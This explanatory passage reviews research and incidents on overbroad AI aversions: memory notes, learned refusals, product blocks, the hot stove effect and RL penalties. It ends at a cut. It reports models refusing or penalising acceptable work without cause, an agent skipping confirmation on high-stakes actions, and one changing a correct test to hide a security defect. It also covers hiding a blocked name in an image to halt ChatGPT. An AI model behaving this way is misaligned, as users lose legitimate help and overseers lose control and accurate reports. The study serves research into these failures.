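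One of the notes came from a student who blamed a bad semester on lenient marking, and it included the rule "Rigor over reassurance". Later, Opus 4.7 commented on a business plan to serve existing and new customers at the same time. Without the notes in memory, it praised the plan for rejecting a false choice between the two groups and claimed no flaws in ten attempts. With the notes, it claimed flaws in all ten, and in one reply it called the same point a straw man because nobody had proposed such a choice.

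The notes affected other work too. All five models gave lower grades to strong solutions to mathematical olympiad problems, although the average drop was at most about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 3. With six of ten notes, Sonnet 4.6 marked down a proof that human graders had given full marks, objecting to a missing step that it had filled in for itself when it had no note. The models also became less likely to prefer the better of two poems when it was labelled as the user's. Opus 4.7 chose it in 55% of pairs without a note and 24% with one.

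These users had complained about reviewers who missed real errors, so they wanted some extra strictness, but they had no reason to want a reviewer who invented errors. The effect also depended on what the notes said. When users had asked for kindness after a painful event, the resulting notes made models too lenient. Opus 4.7, for example, missed the error in 21.8% of incorrect mathematical solutions, up from 15.6%.

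The experiment is good evidence that one event can be enough to change a model's behavior and that the effect can spread. However, the model was not penalized, since the users were complaining about other people's feedback. Opus 4.7 wrote a note in only 70% of the conversations, and the researchers reran the others until it did, so an average complaint would have less effect than the figures suggest. GPT-5.6, the only model from another developer, became only slightly more critical. The researchers also did not follow a note through weeks of use. The reason to expect a lasting effect is that the software keeps loading the same file.

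### Overbroad notes and overapplied records

A lesson can spread too far because the agent wrote a note broader than the original event, or because it applied an accurate record where the record doesn't fit. Liang and colleagues define the difference by adding two sets to sc(H), the situations that warrant the lesson:

- sc(m) contains the situations that the memory m covers as written.
- scπ(m) contains the situations in which the agent π actually acts on the memory.

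A note is too broad if sc(m) includes situations outside sc(H). Suppose the agent acts on the memory in a situation x where the lesson is not warranted. If x is in sc(m), the agent is following an overbroad note. Otherwise, the agent is overgeneralizing when it reads the note.

Suppose a student wants strict marking only for exam practice, which makes up a tenth of the work they later send. An agent that writes "be strict when marking exam practice" and follows its notes exactly will be strict only with that tenth. If it writes only "be strict", it will be too strict with the other 90%. An agent that doesn't follow its notes exactly might guess, even from the first note, that the student wants strict comments on a wedding speech.

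A full transcript of the original conversation keeps every condition, so if an agent misapplies it, the error is in how the agent reads it. Liang and colleagues used transcripts to test for such errors in a study of the opposite failure, overbroad permission. During small coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file, users told agents to stop asking for confirmation. With a note from one such chore in memory, Sonnet 4.6 acted without asking in about 80% of simulated high-stakes tasks where it should have asked, compared with under 1% without memory. With the transcript, it did so in about a third. Turning the event into a note therefore made the problem much worse, but an accurate record also caused harm. In Opus 4.8, notes and transcripts had similar and much smaller effects.

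The researchers also audited 599 of these permission notes. A language model rated each note and the original instruction on a five-level scale, from a single action on one occasion to irreversible actions that affect other people. The model rated 93% of the notes as broader than the instruction, by about two levels on average. The researchers did not audit the rigor notes this way, but about 92% of those contained an explicit rule for judging the user's work, so many were probably also broader than the instruction.

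Narrower notes were nearly as harmful, though. Notes at the middle level or below led to unsafe actions in 79% of cases, compared with 86% for notes at the highest level. GPT-5.6 wrote a standing rule in only 15% of its permission notes, compared with 69% to 94% for the Claude models, but its notes still affected most kinds of task. An agent may therefore apply its notes unreasonably even if they seem reasonable to a user who reads them.

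When the researchers put about 2,300 characters of unrelated text about the user's hobbies in the memory file before the chore, Sonnet 4.6 wrote fewer standing rules. The rules it did write had about the same effect as those written without the added text.

Ordinary successes can also produce bad rules. In another experiment, agents repaired an outdated software test by changing it to match correct code. They later faced a correct test and code with a defect, often a security fault. After one repair, Sonnet 5's notes led it to change the correct test and hide the defect in 54% of cases, compared with 3% without memory. After ten repairs, the rate was 82% with notes but under 1% with transcripts, so nearly all the harm came from turning the repairs into notes.

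Liang and colleagues suggest training models to record the task, the occasion and who gave permission. Agent software could also store a scope with each memory, and ask the user before relying on a remembered preference to take an irreversible action. When the stakes are high, models could learn to treat preferences as evidence rather than instructions. The researchers tested none of these safeguards. They recommend judging any fix by what the agent does, because even notes that seemed narrow led to unsafe actions.

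Their results don't show how often deployed agents make such mistakes, because they chose only later tasks outside the lesson's scope and loaded each memory automatically. A product that searches through years of notes may not retrieve the harmful note, or may retrieve others that counteract it.

### Notes that get worse with rewriting

Many agents revise their notes after every task and merge new lessons with old ones. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested whether useful lessons survive these revisions. They used puzzles from the ARC-AGI family, in which a solver works out a rule from a few example grids.

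GPT-5.4 solved all 19 puzzles in one set without memory. The researchers then gave it the correct solutions one at a time and had it update its notes after each. After ten rounds, it solved only 10 of the 19. When it wrote its notes from all the solutions at once, it still solved all 19.

Testing a model on puzzles it has just solved exaggerates any later decline, because some of those successes were luck. But the decline also appeared in a larger test with 33 puzzles and ten runs, where the average success rate fell from 58.5% without memory to 38.5% after ten rounds of updates.

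Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the same puzzles in the same order but restricted what it could do to its notes, to find out which part of the updating caused the damage.

| How the model kept its memory | Puzzles solved afterwards |
|---|---|
| Rewrote existing notes | 43.2% |
| Only added notes, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Added and deleted notes but never edited them | 64.0% |
| Only added notes, without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
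| Kept full records and wrote no notes | 76.6% |

Rewriting the notes did harm, and so did letting the model see old notes while it wrote new ones, probably because errors in one note influenced the next. Even without these two problems, notes were less useful than full records, so the model lost some information when it first turned a puzzle into a lesson.

Lessons often lost the conditions under which they applied. In a simulated household, for instance, notes about one chore interfered with a similar chore that also required cleaning the object. In a simulated online shop, a single bad entry led the agent to keep clicking "Next" when it should have bought something, and the agent succeeded more often after the researchers deleted that entry.

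The problem also occurred with more capable models. With each of the four recent models the researchers tried, a coding agent that had full control over its own memory improved at first and then declined. With Claude Sonnet 5, the agent still finished at 48%, above the 40% it scored without memory.

These experiments used successes and correct solutions, with no complaints or penalties. They make it plausible that an accurate note about one failure could turn into a broad rule after enough rewriting, but they didn't test this. An agent that keeps rewriting its notes might also lose the record of the failure.

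### When a failure does not lead to avoidance

Models can also learn too little from failure. *ImplicitMemBench* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) includes 100 tests based on animal conditioning. In a typical example, a user asks an assistant three times to run diagnostics, and the tool fails each time. A differently worded request succeeds. After two unrelated questions, the user asks for diagnostics on another server. The assistant passes if its first response is to choose a different tool or give a warning.

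DeepSeek-R1, the best of 17 models, passed 69.7% of these conditioning tests, while all five doctoral students who took them got everything right. Models scored 75.0% on average when they had to learn a preference but only 17.6% when they had to learn to hold something back. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. The tests measure only whether avoidance appears, so an assistant with an overbroad aversion could score well.

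In the standard tests, the failures appeared earlier in the same conversation, and the assistant had no note about them. Qin and colleagues also tried storing the exact pairing of cue and failure in a memory system. With the pairing stored, the score of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, rose from 35.7% to 76.0%, while DeepSeek-R1's score barely changed. Three systems that managed their own memory gave mixed results, and two still scored 25% or less. A written lesson can therefore produce avoidance that the experience alone did not, at least in a weak model.

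The record of one refusal also has little effect by itself. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) placed earlier refusals in the input of seven models before giving them legitimate tasks. One earlier refusal raised the share of tasks wrongly refused by at most 2.4 percentage points in any model. After twenty, Llama-3.1-8B wrongly refused 14.8% of tasks, up from zero, but Qwen3-30B wrongly refused under 1%. A rigor note also comes from one event, but its effect is much larger, which may be because it gives the model a rule to follow.

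Studies that use histories written by researchers may underestimate the harm that an agent's own experience does. *Experience Rot* (2026) examined agents whose earlier experience had gone out of date. Agents that had done the earlier task themselves succeeded in 46% of tasks. When researchers had written the history instead, agents succeeded in 58% of tasks, or 88% if the history included a step that checked the result, which the agents copied.

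Small models can even become more likely to repeat a mistake after seeing it fail. Agent software usually adds a failed tool call, along with its error message, to the text that the model reads next. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured whether this helps, using calls with errors such as a missing argument or a date in the wrong format. The measure is called the corrective gain:

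G = log π(failed call | before the failure) − log π(failed call | after the failure)

G is positive if the record makes the model less likely to write the same call again. It was negative in all six models tested (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters). The average probability of the failed call, among four candidates, rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement of the call. In the largest model, the log probability of the failed call rose by 11.67 with the neutral message and by another 2.24 with the error message. Most of the increase therefore came from the model's tendency to copy a call that was already present. Across the models, this copying accounted for 83% of the effect.

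Describing the failure in plain words, without quoting the call, removed 76% of the effect. Exact repeats fell from an average of 19% to between 0% and 2%, depending on the model. Stating only that the attempt had failed worked about as well, so leaving out the call mattered more than explaining the error. Adding an instruction not to repeat failed calls did not measurably change their probability.

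In a further test, a model with half a billion weights worked through 24 tasks by itself. Under the usual arrangement, 31% of its failed calls were exact repeats of earlier failures. Plain descriptions reduced this to 16%, though with so few tasks the difference could be due to chance. The model did not complete more tasks. Deleting the failures raised the share of repeats to 80%, because the model always chose the most likely next token and so made the same mistake whenever it saw the same input.

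Commercial agents mostly run on far larger models than the six small ones Gumaan tested, and the effect was weaker in the larger models of each family. Gumaan warns against using these six to predict the size at which it would disappear. A memory note usually describes a failure without quoting it, which is an advantage for a small model. But the agent writing the description can also leave out the conditions of the original event, as happened in most of the permission notes.

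## Blocks that companies add after a public failure

Sometimes a product avoids a subject because the company blocked it after a public failure, even though the underlying model never learned to avoid it. To users, the refusal looks much the same as one the model learned.

### How a block works

A photo app gives each picture a score for every label it can apply, such as "dog" or "beach", and uses the high-scoring labels to answer searches. A label block removes one label from the results. Even if the model gives a picture a 99.9% probability of showing a gorilla, a search for "gorilla" will find nothing.

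A name filter checks a chatbot's conversation against a list of names and cuts off the reply if it finds a match. Topic bans are harder to build because people can ask about a topic in many ways. The company needs a long list of terms or a second model that detects requests about the topic. When a request matches, the user gets a fixed message instead of an answer.

Training a more capable main model doesn't lift these blocks. A word list blocks every use of the listed words and nothing else, whereas a learned refusal can spread to similar requests. In August 2026, a user complained that Google Photos found nothing in their own library for "weed", "cannabis" or "marijuana". A search for "hemp" brought up the pictures, according to Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026), and words like "beer" and "cigarette" worked normally.

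### Google Photos and the gorilla label

In 2015, Jacky Alciné, a programmer in Brooklyn, found that the new Google Photos app had grouped pictures of him and a friend, both Black, under the label "Gorillas". He posted a screenshot on Twitter. A senior Google engineer replied about two hours later and asked to examine the data in his account, according to CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans*. Google apologised and said it would stop applying the label to groups of photos. It also promised longer-term work on recognising dark-skinned faces, according to PetaPixel's *Google's Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas*.

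More than two years after the 2015 incident, Wired's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) tested the app on 40,000 images. The app found pandas and poodles but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey". It still found baboons, gibbons and orangutans, as well as capuchin and colobus monkeys if the search left out the word "monkey". Google confirmed that it had blocked "gorilla" after the incident and was now blocking the other three terms too.

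MIT Technology Review's *Google Photos Still Has a Problem with Gorillas* (2018) reported that Cloud Vision, an image-recognition service Google offers to other businesses, could label gorillas correctly at the time. The gap in Google Photos was therefore Google's decision and not a limit of its technology.

The New York Times repeated the test in 2023 with 44 images, PetaPixel reported. Google Photos found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, chimpanzees, monkeys, baboons or orangutans, although searches for baboons and orangutans had worked in 2018. A Google spokesman said the company prevented the app from labelling anything as a monkey or ape, so the small number of images is unlikely to be the only reason for the missing results. The block had probably grown from one species to a large group.

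Apple's photo app had the same gap. It returned results for "gorilla" only when the word appeared in a picture, such as on a roll of Gorilla Tape. The Museum of Failure's *Google PHOTOS* claims that Apple copied Google's solution, which would mean that one company's failure produced an aversion in another company's product. Apple declined to comment.

Google's stated reason was that the benefit of the labels "does not outweigh the risk of harm". This is a serious argument at the scale of Google Photos, which had 500 million users in 2018. If each user had 1,000 pictures of people and the app mislabelled only one picture in a billion, 500 pictures would still carry the offensive label. If one such label also does as much harm as a million successful gorilla searches do good, the same calculation as for Cursor's Tab shows that the app should use the label only when it is more than 99.9999%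 sure, which even a much better model might not achieve.

Critics, including the Museum of Failure, object that Google hid the error without fixing its cause. The museum blames biased and incomplete training data. AlgorithmWatch's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* gives some evidence that the problem extended beyond the "gorilla" label. In 2020, the organisation showed that Google's image labelling had identified a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand as a "gun", an error that blocking "gorilla" could not prevent.

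Cloud Vision's success with gorillas is weaker support for the critics, because it shows that Google could recognise the animals but not that its software would never again apply the label to a person. The two sides are also partly addressing different questions, since Google's argument justifies withholding a risky label while the risk remains, and the critics are asking why the risk remained for so long. A narrower block, covering only pictures that contain people, would depend on software that reliably detects dark-skinned faces.

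It is unclear whether the gorilla block still exists in 2026. The Museum of Failure says on an undated page that the block remained "nearly a decade later", but describes no new test. The report on cannabis searches suggests that Google Photos still blocks some words, but it rests mainly on one user's complaint.

This is among the clearest cases of a deployed system changing after a single event. One complaint led to a block that came to cover other animals and lasted at least eight years. The block was irreversible only in the weak sense that it did not fade with ordinary use. Google could have removed it at any time, but a hidden label gives the company no new evidence about whether it has become safe.

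### Names that ended a ChatGPT conversation

In April 2023, an Australian mayor, Brian Hood, complained that ChatGPT had named him among the people found guilty in a bribery case. His lawyers said he had reported the bribes, according to Fortune (2023). Hood threatened to sue, and OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) reports that by the middle of that year, ChatGPT was failing whenever his name came up. The filter therefore also blocked true statements about him.

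The practice drew wide attention in November 2024, when users found that any prompt containing the name "David Mayer" ended the conversation. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported that the names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, had the same effect. Ars Technica's list of such names also included Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

Two observations indicate that the model itself had no trouble with these names. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, ChatGPT began to answer "Who is David Mayer?", then erased its text and showed an error. Ars Technica found that the names caused no problem for developers who used OpenAI's models through its API.

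Hood's is the only blocked name for which the triggering complaint is well documented. Ars Technica infers that the other people on the list had also complained about false statements. Turley wrote in April 2023 that ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment scandal about him, but he told 404 Media that he had not sued and that OpenAI had never contacted him. Mark Walters did sue OpenAI for defamation, yet ChatGPT still produced his name. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* dismissed Ars Technica's explanation as speculation, and the Ars Technica reporter replied that the filter dated from the agreement with Hood. That supports the idea that the filter began with a single complaint, but it doesn't explain how each later name was added.

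A filter that blocks a name also affects other people with that name. A teacher with a student called David Mayer could not have used ChatGPT to sort the class list. People could also exploit the filter. Riley Goodside, who worked on prompts at Scale AI, put the name in faint type inside a picture of an equation. ChatGPT stopped when it read the picture, and a user might not have known why.

Public attention led OpenAI to lift the block on "David Mayer" within about a week of the first posts about it. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. According to The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*, the other names stayed blocked. OpenAI had presumably blocked those on purpose, and Hood's name had by then been on the list for roughly a year and a half.

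### A pause and a precaution at Gemini

In February 2024, Google stopped its chatbot Gemini from creating any images of people, three weeks after launching the feature, because some of the pictures had been inaccurate or offensive. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, blamed two faults. First, Google had tuned the system to avoid known failures of earlier image generators and to show a range of people, but had not allowed for requests where a range was wrong, such as those about a particular historical setting. Second, the model had become "way more cautious than we intended" and refused harmless prompts.

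Gemini already had an overbroad aversion before Google added a block. Google then paused all requests for pictures of people, including those that had caused no trouble. Precautions against older failures had contributed to the new failure that led to this much broader restriction.

This restriction lasted about six months for paying users. In August 2024, Google began to restore the feature for subscribers, starting in English, with a new image model, Imagen 3. Google's *New in Gemini* mentions technical improvements, better test sets and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). The new version still blocked realistic images of identifiable people and all images of minors. Some free users got the feature later, Li reported in *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users*.

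Google had called the pause temporary from the start, and it had a clear commercial reason to end it, because pictures of people are a large part of what users want from an image generator. Few people search their photos for gorillas. This difference in demand probably explains more than the seriousness of the original mistakes about how long the two blocks lasted.

Gemini's limits on election questions began as a precaution. Google announced them in December 2023 and introduced them in countries with elections the next year, citing "an abundance of caution", according to The Guardian's *Google's AI Chatbot Gemini Restricts Election-Related Queries* (2024). TechCrunch noted that the change in India came days after the government told technology companies to get permission before launching new AI models. The case is a useful comparison because a topic ban can be broad and long-lasting even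 when no single failure prompted it.

Gemini's ban on election topics covered parties, candidates and politicians. Its fixed reply was "I'm still learning how to answer this question", which suggested that the model lacked the ability. But TechCrunch got answers to some questions by misspelling them, so the model could at least attempt a reply. Gemini also declined to discuss the 2024 assassination attempt on Donald Trump, which was major news as well as an election topic, according to Fox Business' *Google AI chatbot refuses to answer questions about Trump assassination attempt*.

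The limits outlasted the elections that had prompted them. Android Authority's *Censorship* (2025) still listed politics among Gemini's forbidden topics in March 2025, four months after the US presidential vote. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) found in a quick test that Gemini was answering election questions by June 2026, although Google's default search page still left out AI content for them. In September, Google said it was adding polling places, registration deadlines and live results to the Gemini app (Richardson, 2026, *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*).

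Changing expectations may have helped to end the ban. Bernard notes that OpenAI and Anthropic now count refusals to discuss certain political topics against their models when they measure political bias, but there is no direct evidence that this persuaded Google.

### ChatGPT and mental health

OpenAI tightened ChatGPT's safeguards in 2025 after several events. In August, *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) referred to "recent heartbreaking cases" of people who used the chatbot during acute crises. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published the following week, the company said it would send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, and introduce parental controls within a month.

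Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as writing in October that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" to protect people with mental health problems, and that many users without such problems found it less useful. He said that OpenAI now had tools to reduce the serious risks, so it could relax the restrictions in most cases. It would also allow erotica for verified adults, probably from December.

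OpenAI also worked on the failure itself, which a block alone does not do. With advice from more than 170 mental health experts, it updated the model to recognise distress and respond better. This reduced unwanted responses by 65% to 80%, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users* (Panzer, 2026) reported that the company began estimating which account holders were under 18 in January 2026. If these estimates are accurate, they let a company restrict some users without restricting everyone.

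OpenAI's age predictions were not accurate enough for erotica. They were wrong for about one user in ten in internal tests, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Advisers feared unhealthy emotional attachments, and some investors thought the profit was too small for the risk. OpenAI delayed ChatGPT's erotica feature twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026.

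The engineers also found it harder than expected to get the models to produce sexual content reliably. OpenAI had trained the models to avoid it, so deleting a rule could not solve the problem. When the engineers trained on data that included sexual material, the models also described illegal acts, which were difficult to filter out.

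## Why avoidance prevents its own correction

Once Google's photo app stopped using the gorilla label, its results could not show whether the label had become safe to use. A learner that avoids something likewise gets no new evidence about it. Someone who eats at a good restaurant on a bad night may never go back, but someone who eats at a mediocre one on an unusually good night will return, and later meals will correct the first impression. Over time, the errors that remain are mostly underestimates of how good something is.

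Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect. The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, nor on a cold one. For the effect to occur, the learner only has to prefer what has gone well so far, so an aversion can persist even if the learner gave the bad experience no unusual weight.

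The bias is strongest against risky or new options, which are more likely to look worse at first than they are. Denrell and March found that slower, less precise or more forgetful learning reduces the bias, because the learner goes back to options it would otherwise have dropped. But the learner also stays longer with options that really are bad. An agent's memory notes offer little of this protection, because the software loads the same words every time.

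There is some evidence of the effect in people. *Hot Stove Effect*, a summary of the research, describes a 2016 study by Dittmar and Duchin, which found that managers who had worked at firms that filed for bankruptcy or suffered other financial shocks later borrowed and invested less. That fits the hot stove effect, but some of those managers may simply have learned a sound lesson about debt.

### A worked example

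The bias appears even if the learner only tries an option less often instead of avoiding it completely. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives an example with payoffs drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The learner takes two samples. If their average is positive, it takes ten more, and if it is negative, only one more. Its final estimate is the plain average of all its samples.

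Suppose the first two samples average 1, for a total of 2. The next ten add nothing on average, so the expected final estimate is 2/12, or about 0.17. If the first two average −1, the expected final estimate is −2/3. Good and bad starts are equally likely, but after a bad start the final estimate retains four times as much of the initial error.

Over all possible starts, the expected final estimate is −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end below zero. Only about 20% of those who start below zero climb above it, while about 37% of those who start above it fall below. The general formula for the expected estimate is

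−σ√k (h − l) / (√(2π) (k + l)(k + h))

where k is the number of first samples, h and l are the numbers of later samples after a good and a bad start, and σ is the standard deviation. If h and l are equal, the bias disappears. If σ is 5 instead of 1, the bias is five times as large, at −0.705.

Denrell proves that the direction of the bias doesn't depend on the normal distribution. Whenever better early results lead a learner to take more samples, its average will be too low in expectation. The same holds for learners that give more weight to recent results. If worse early results lead the learner to take more samples, the bias reverses. The theorem implies that a company that investigated every failure at length and hardly checked its successes would end up slightly too optimistic.

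A learner that keeps sampling an option will eventually correct the bias, since the average of many samples approaches the true mean, but a learner that stops gets no new samples to correct it. *Greedy* learners, which always choose the option with the best record so far, can settle permanently on the wrong one. According to *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026), this can happen with substantial probability even when they begin with many samples.

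The main positive results for greedy learners come from problems in which the learner sees a description of the situation before each choice, and the reward depends on that description in a simple way. A trial in one situation then gives evidence about others. A language model that answers many kinds of requests may be closer to this case. If an aversion can spread through its weights from one request to similar ones, a correction can spread the same way.

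### When the learner allows for small samples

One might expect a Bayesian learner to escape the bias, because it accounts for how little three samples prove. It starts with a prior, a belief about how common good and bad options are, and changes that belief less when it has fewer samples.

Denrell shows that rational learners have no bias on average. A rational learner can't predict which way its belief will move next, because if it could, it would already have changed that belief. So the average belief across learners stays equal to the average of the prior, whatever rule decides the number of samples.

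Yet most of these learners end up too pessimistic. Suppose the options' true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the learners use the same rule of two samples followed by ten or one. Half of the options have true values below zero, but 53.4% of the learners end with a belief below zero. The share rises to 57.7% if the variance of the payoff noise is 5 instead of 1.

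The two results are compatible because the pessimists have fewer samples and therefore hold milder beliefs. For example, the beliefs of six learners at −1 and four at 1.5 average zero, although most of the learners are below zero. So if most agents in a group are too pessimistic about a tool, that doesn't prove any of them learned badly.

### How a penalty makes new tries rarer

In reinforcement learning, a penalty can determine how long the model will take to test its verdict again. Developers often subtract a charge from the reward for moving away from the old model, measured by the KL divergence between the two. A number β sets the size of the charge. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the policy, meaning the set of response probabilities, that makes the best trade-off:

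new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

At the best trade-off, moving a little probability from one response to another gains nothing, so the reward minus β × log(new probability / old probability) must be the same for every response. Solving for the new probability gives the rule.

Suppose a response has a probability of 0.2, and training gives it a reward of −5 and all other responses a reward of 0, with β at 1. The response's weight falls to 0.2 × exp(−5), or about 0.00135, while the other responses keep their combined weight of 0.8. Dividing by the total gives the response a new probability of about 0.0017, so the model would produce it about once in 595 tries.

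| Reward for the response | Probability after training | One try in about |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 5 |
| −1 | 0.084 | 12 |
| −5 | 0.0017 | 595 |
| −10 | 0.000011 | 88,000 |

Doubling the penalty from −5 to −10 makes the model try the response about 150 times less often, and halving β has the same effect. This sensitivity is the best theoretical reason to think that a heavily weighted event could have a longer-lasting effect than an ordinary one. If the penalty was a mistake, a model that tries the response once in 12 attempts will soon produce evidence of the mistake, but a model that tries it once in 88,000 may never do so before the next release.

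However, the rule describes the result of a full training run, not of one gradient step. A single complaint could have this effect only if the reward model came to score the response at −5 and developers then trained against that score for long enough.

The rule also shows when the change would be easy to reverse. If the developers set the reward back to 0 and retrain from the old model, the probability returns to 0.2. If they start from the penalised model instead, a reward of 0 leaves the probability at 0.0017, and restoring it to 0.2 takes a reward of +5. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out the extreme case, in which the starting model gives a response a probability of exactly zero. No reward can then raise that probability under this kind of training.

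Language models rarely give any response a probability of exactly zero, but a model has to produce a response during training before it can be rewarded for it. A response with a probability of 0.0017 will be missing from 98.7% of GRPO groups of eight attempts at a prompt. If the other attempts are all refusals, they are likely to all earn the same reward.

The model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same reward. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) proves this by showing that each reward then equals the group's average, so every attempt gets a credit of zero. The size of the reward makes no difference. If developers penalize refusals heavily but the model refuses in all eight attempts, each attempt gets the same penalty, and the comparison with the average cancels it.

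This happens often. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that 85% of groups gave no learning signal at the worst point of training, which left the model "effectively frozen". *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on reinforcement learning, advises developers to track the share of these groups from the first step, because the usual dashboards can look normal after learning has stopped.

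### Agents that kept avoiding a route

The clearest demonstration that avoidance can outlast punishment comes from small simulated agents. In *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, which first appeared in July 2026, Prasad (2027) trained agents to move around a grid with two equally distant goals. A corridor lined with lava led to the more valuable goal. The other goal was worth 15% as much and had an open approach.

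Agents trained without an extra penalty took the risky route 73% of the time. Prasad trained others with a penalty for having a threat in view. As the penalty grew, risky choices fell to 43%, 20%, 10% and 0%, although the agents could still reach a goal. Penalties of the same size but unrelated to the threat produced little or no avoidance.

Next, Prasad took the most avoidant agents, removed the penalty and continued their training. The risky route was now as good as it had ever been, but the agents took it only 20% of the time on average (±39 percentage points over five runs). These figures are consistent with one agent recovering completely and the other four not at all. An agent on the safe route still reached a goal and earned a reward, so nothing prompted it to try the risky one.

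Agents that had learned to seek something out did unlearn it. In another grid, a tile gave a bonus every time the agent stood on it, and agents that kept getting the bonus spent 68% of their time there. When Prasad removed the bonus, that share fell to zero, because the agents kept visiting the tile and found that the bonus was gone. This matches the asymmetry that the hot stove effect predicts: agents corrected their overestimate of the tile but mostly kept the underestimate behind their avoidance.

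Prasad first tried to cure the avoidance by adding a reward for reaching the feared route. This failed because the agents never went there to collect it. Penalizing the safe route worked, with the penalty reduced to zero during training. It pushed the agents onto the feared route, where they found they could survive. When Prasad tested them afterwards without any penalty, they took the feared route 93% of the time. Over 15 runs, that figure and its margin of error are consistent with 14 complete recoveries and one failure.

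Graded exposure also worked in another grid, where agents had learned to avoid a shock tile. Their use of the short route past the tile rose to 90%, compared with 20% when Prasad only removed the shock. In the first grid, exposure may have overshot, since the 93% there is higher than the 73% for agents that were never punished, but with so few runs the difference could be due to chance.

The study provides little evidence about single events because punishment continued throughout training, which lasted 600,000 steps, or 150,000 when Prasad started from an agent that had already learned the task. The agents were small networks with three possible actions, and only five were used to test what happens after the penalty ends. Those five received a fixed amount of extra training, so more of them might have recovered if it had lasted longer. An attempt to repeat the avoidance result in a 3D world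 was uninformative because even unpunished agents avoided the threat there.

A few examples may be enough to teach avoidance if the agent has a separate memory for danger. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) gave an agent a small set of short image sequences that led to a fatal outcome. The memory generated a penalty whenever the agent's situation resembled one of these sequences. The agent learned to keep away from fatal states that it hadn't experienced itself. Changing how close the resemblance had to be could also produce a range of excessive avoidance. Such an agent depends on the examples being right, because the penalty discourages the visits that would show they were wrong.

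Avoidance can persist even when an agent has full information. In *The Irrational Machine* (Howard, 2025), a simulated agent planned its path across a grid that it could see in full. It still made long detours around places where it had learned to expect harm, even though shorter, safe routes were available, because the learned penalty outweighed everything else in its choice of the next step. For an agent like this, seeing that a route is clear isn't enough to end the avoidance unless the observation also lowers the stored penalty.

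### Whether language models learn this way

The hot stove effect depends on the learner avoiding whatever went badly. Language models don't always do this, but training can make them more likely to.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, trained Qwen 2.5 7B on a game with five options, each paying a random amount around its own average. The model had a record of how often it had chosen each option and what that option had paid so far. Before training, it never abandoned the best option for good. After training, it never chose the best option in the second half of 4.7% to 9.4% of games, depending on the training method. Even so, its average reward rose from 0.79 to as much as 1.05 per round.

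The reasoning that the model wrote out gives a likely cause. In the version that abandoned the best option most often, developers had rewarded it for copying a standard method called UCB. UCB adds a bonus to each option's average:

C √(log t / N)

Here t is the number of rounds so far, N is how often the learner has tried the option, and C is a constant, which was 0.5 in this study. The bonus of a neglected option grows with t, so UCB eventually tries it again. The model instead came to use C √(log(N + 1) / N), which doesn't depend on t. For an option tried twice, the UCB bonus rises from 0.70 at round 50 to 0.84 at round 300, but the model's version stays at 0.37. A couple of poor results could therefore rule out an option for the rest of the game, even if the model gave those results no extra weight.

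This kind of training is not the only cause. *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024) had already found that, in many set-ups, models without it chose the best option either almost always or almost never. The paper used the term "suffix failure" for permanent neglect of the best option.

Newer models can also commit too early. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model pass arithmetic questions to one of two helper models over 50 rounds. One helper answered correctly 60% of the time and the other 50%. Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 tended to settle on one helper within the first few rounds, often the worse one. GPT-5 explored somewhat more than the other two.

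In a further test, one helper was right 60% of the time and the other 40%, and Qwen ended up with the worse one in half of the runs. That share fell to 23.3% when Choi and colleagues put the UCB formula in the prompt. It fell to zero when a calculator worked out the scores and Qwen only had to read them, so the model could use a good exploration rule but could not reliably carry one out by itself.

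Some of these results show models ignoring failures rather than developing an aversion. Qwen often stayed with the first helper even when that helper was right only 10% of the time. The small models that Gumaan tested also tended to repeat failed tool calls. In a second test, on repairing programs, the error message made them slightly less likely to repeat the failed code, but their tendency to copy it was stronger. Ignoring failures is a different problem, and it would protect these models from the hot stove effect.

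### What a refusal leaves unknown

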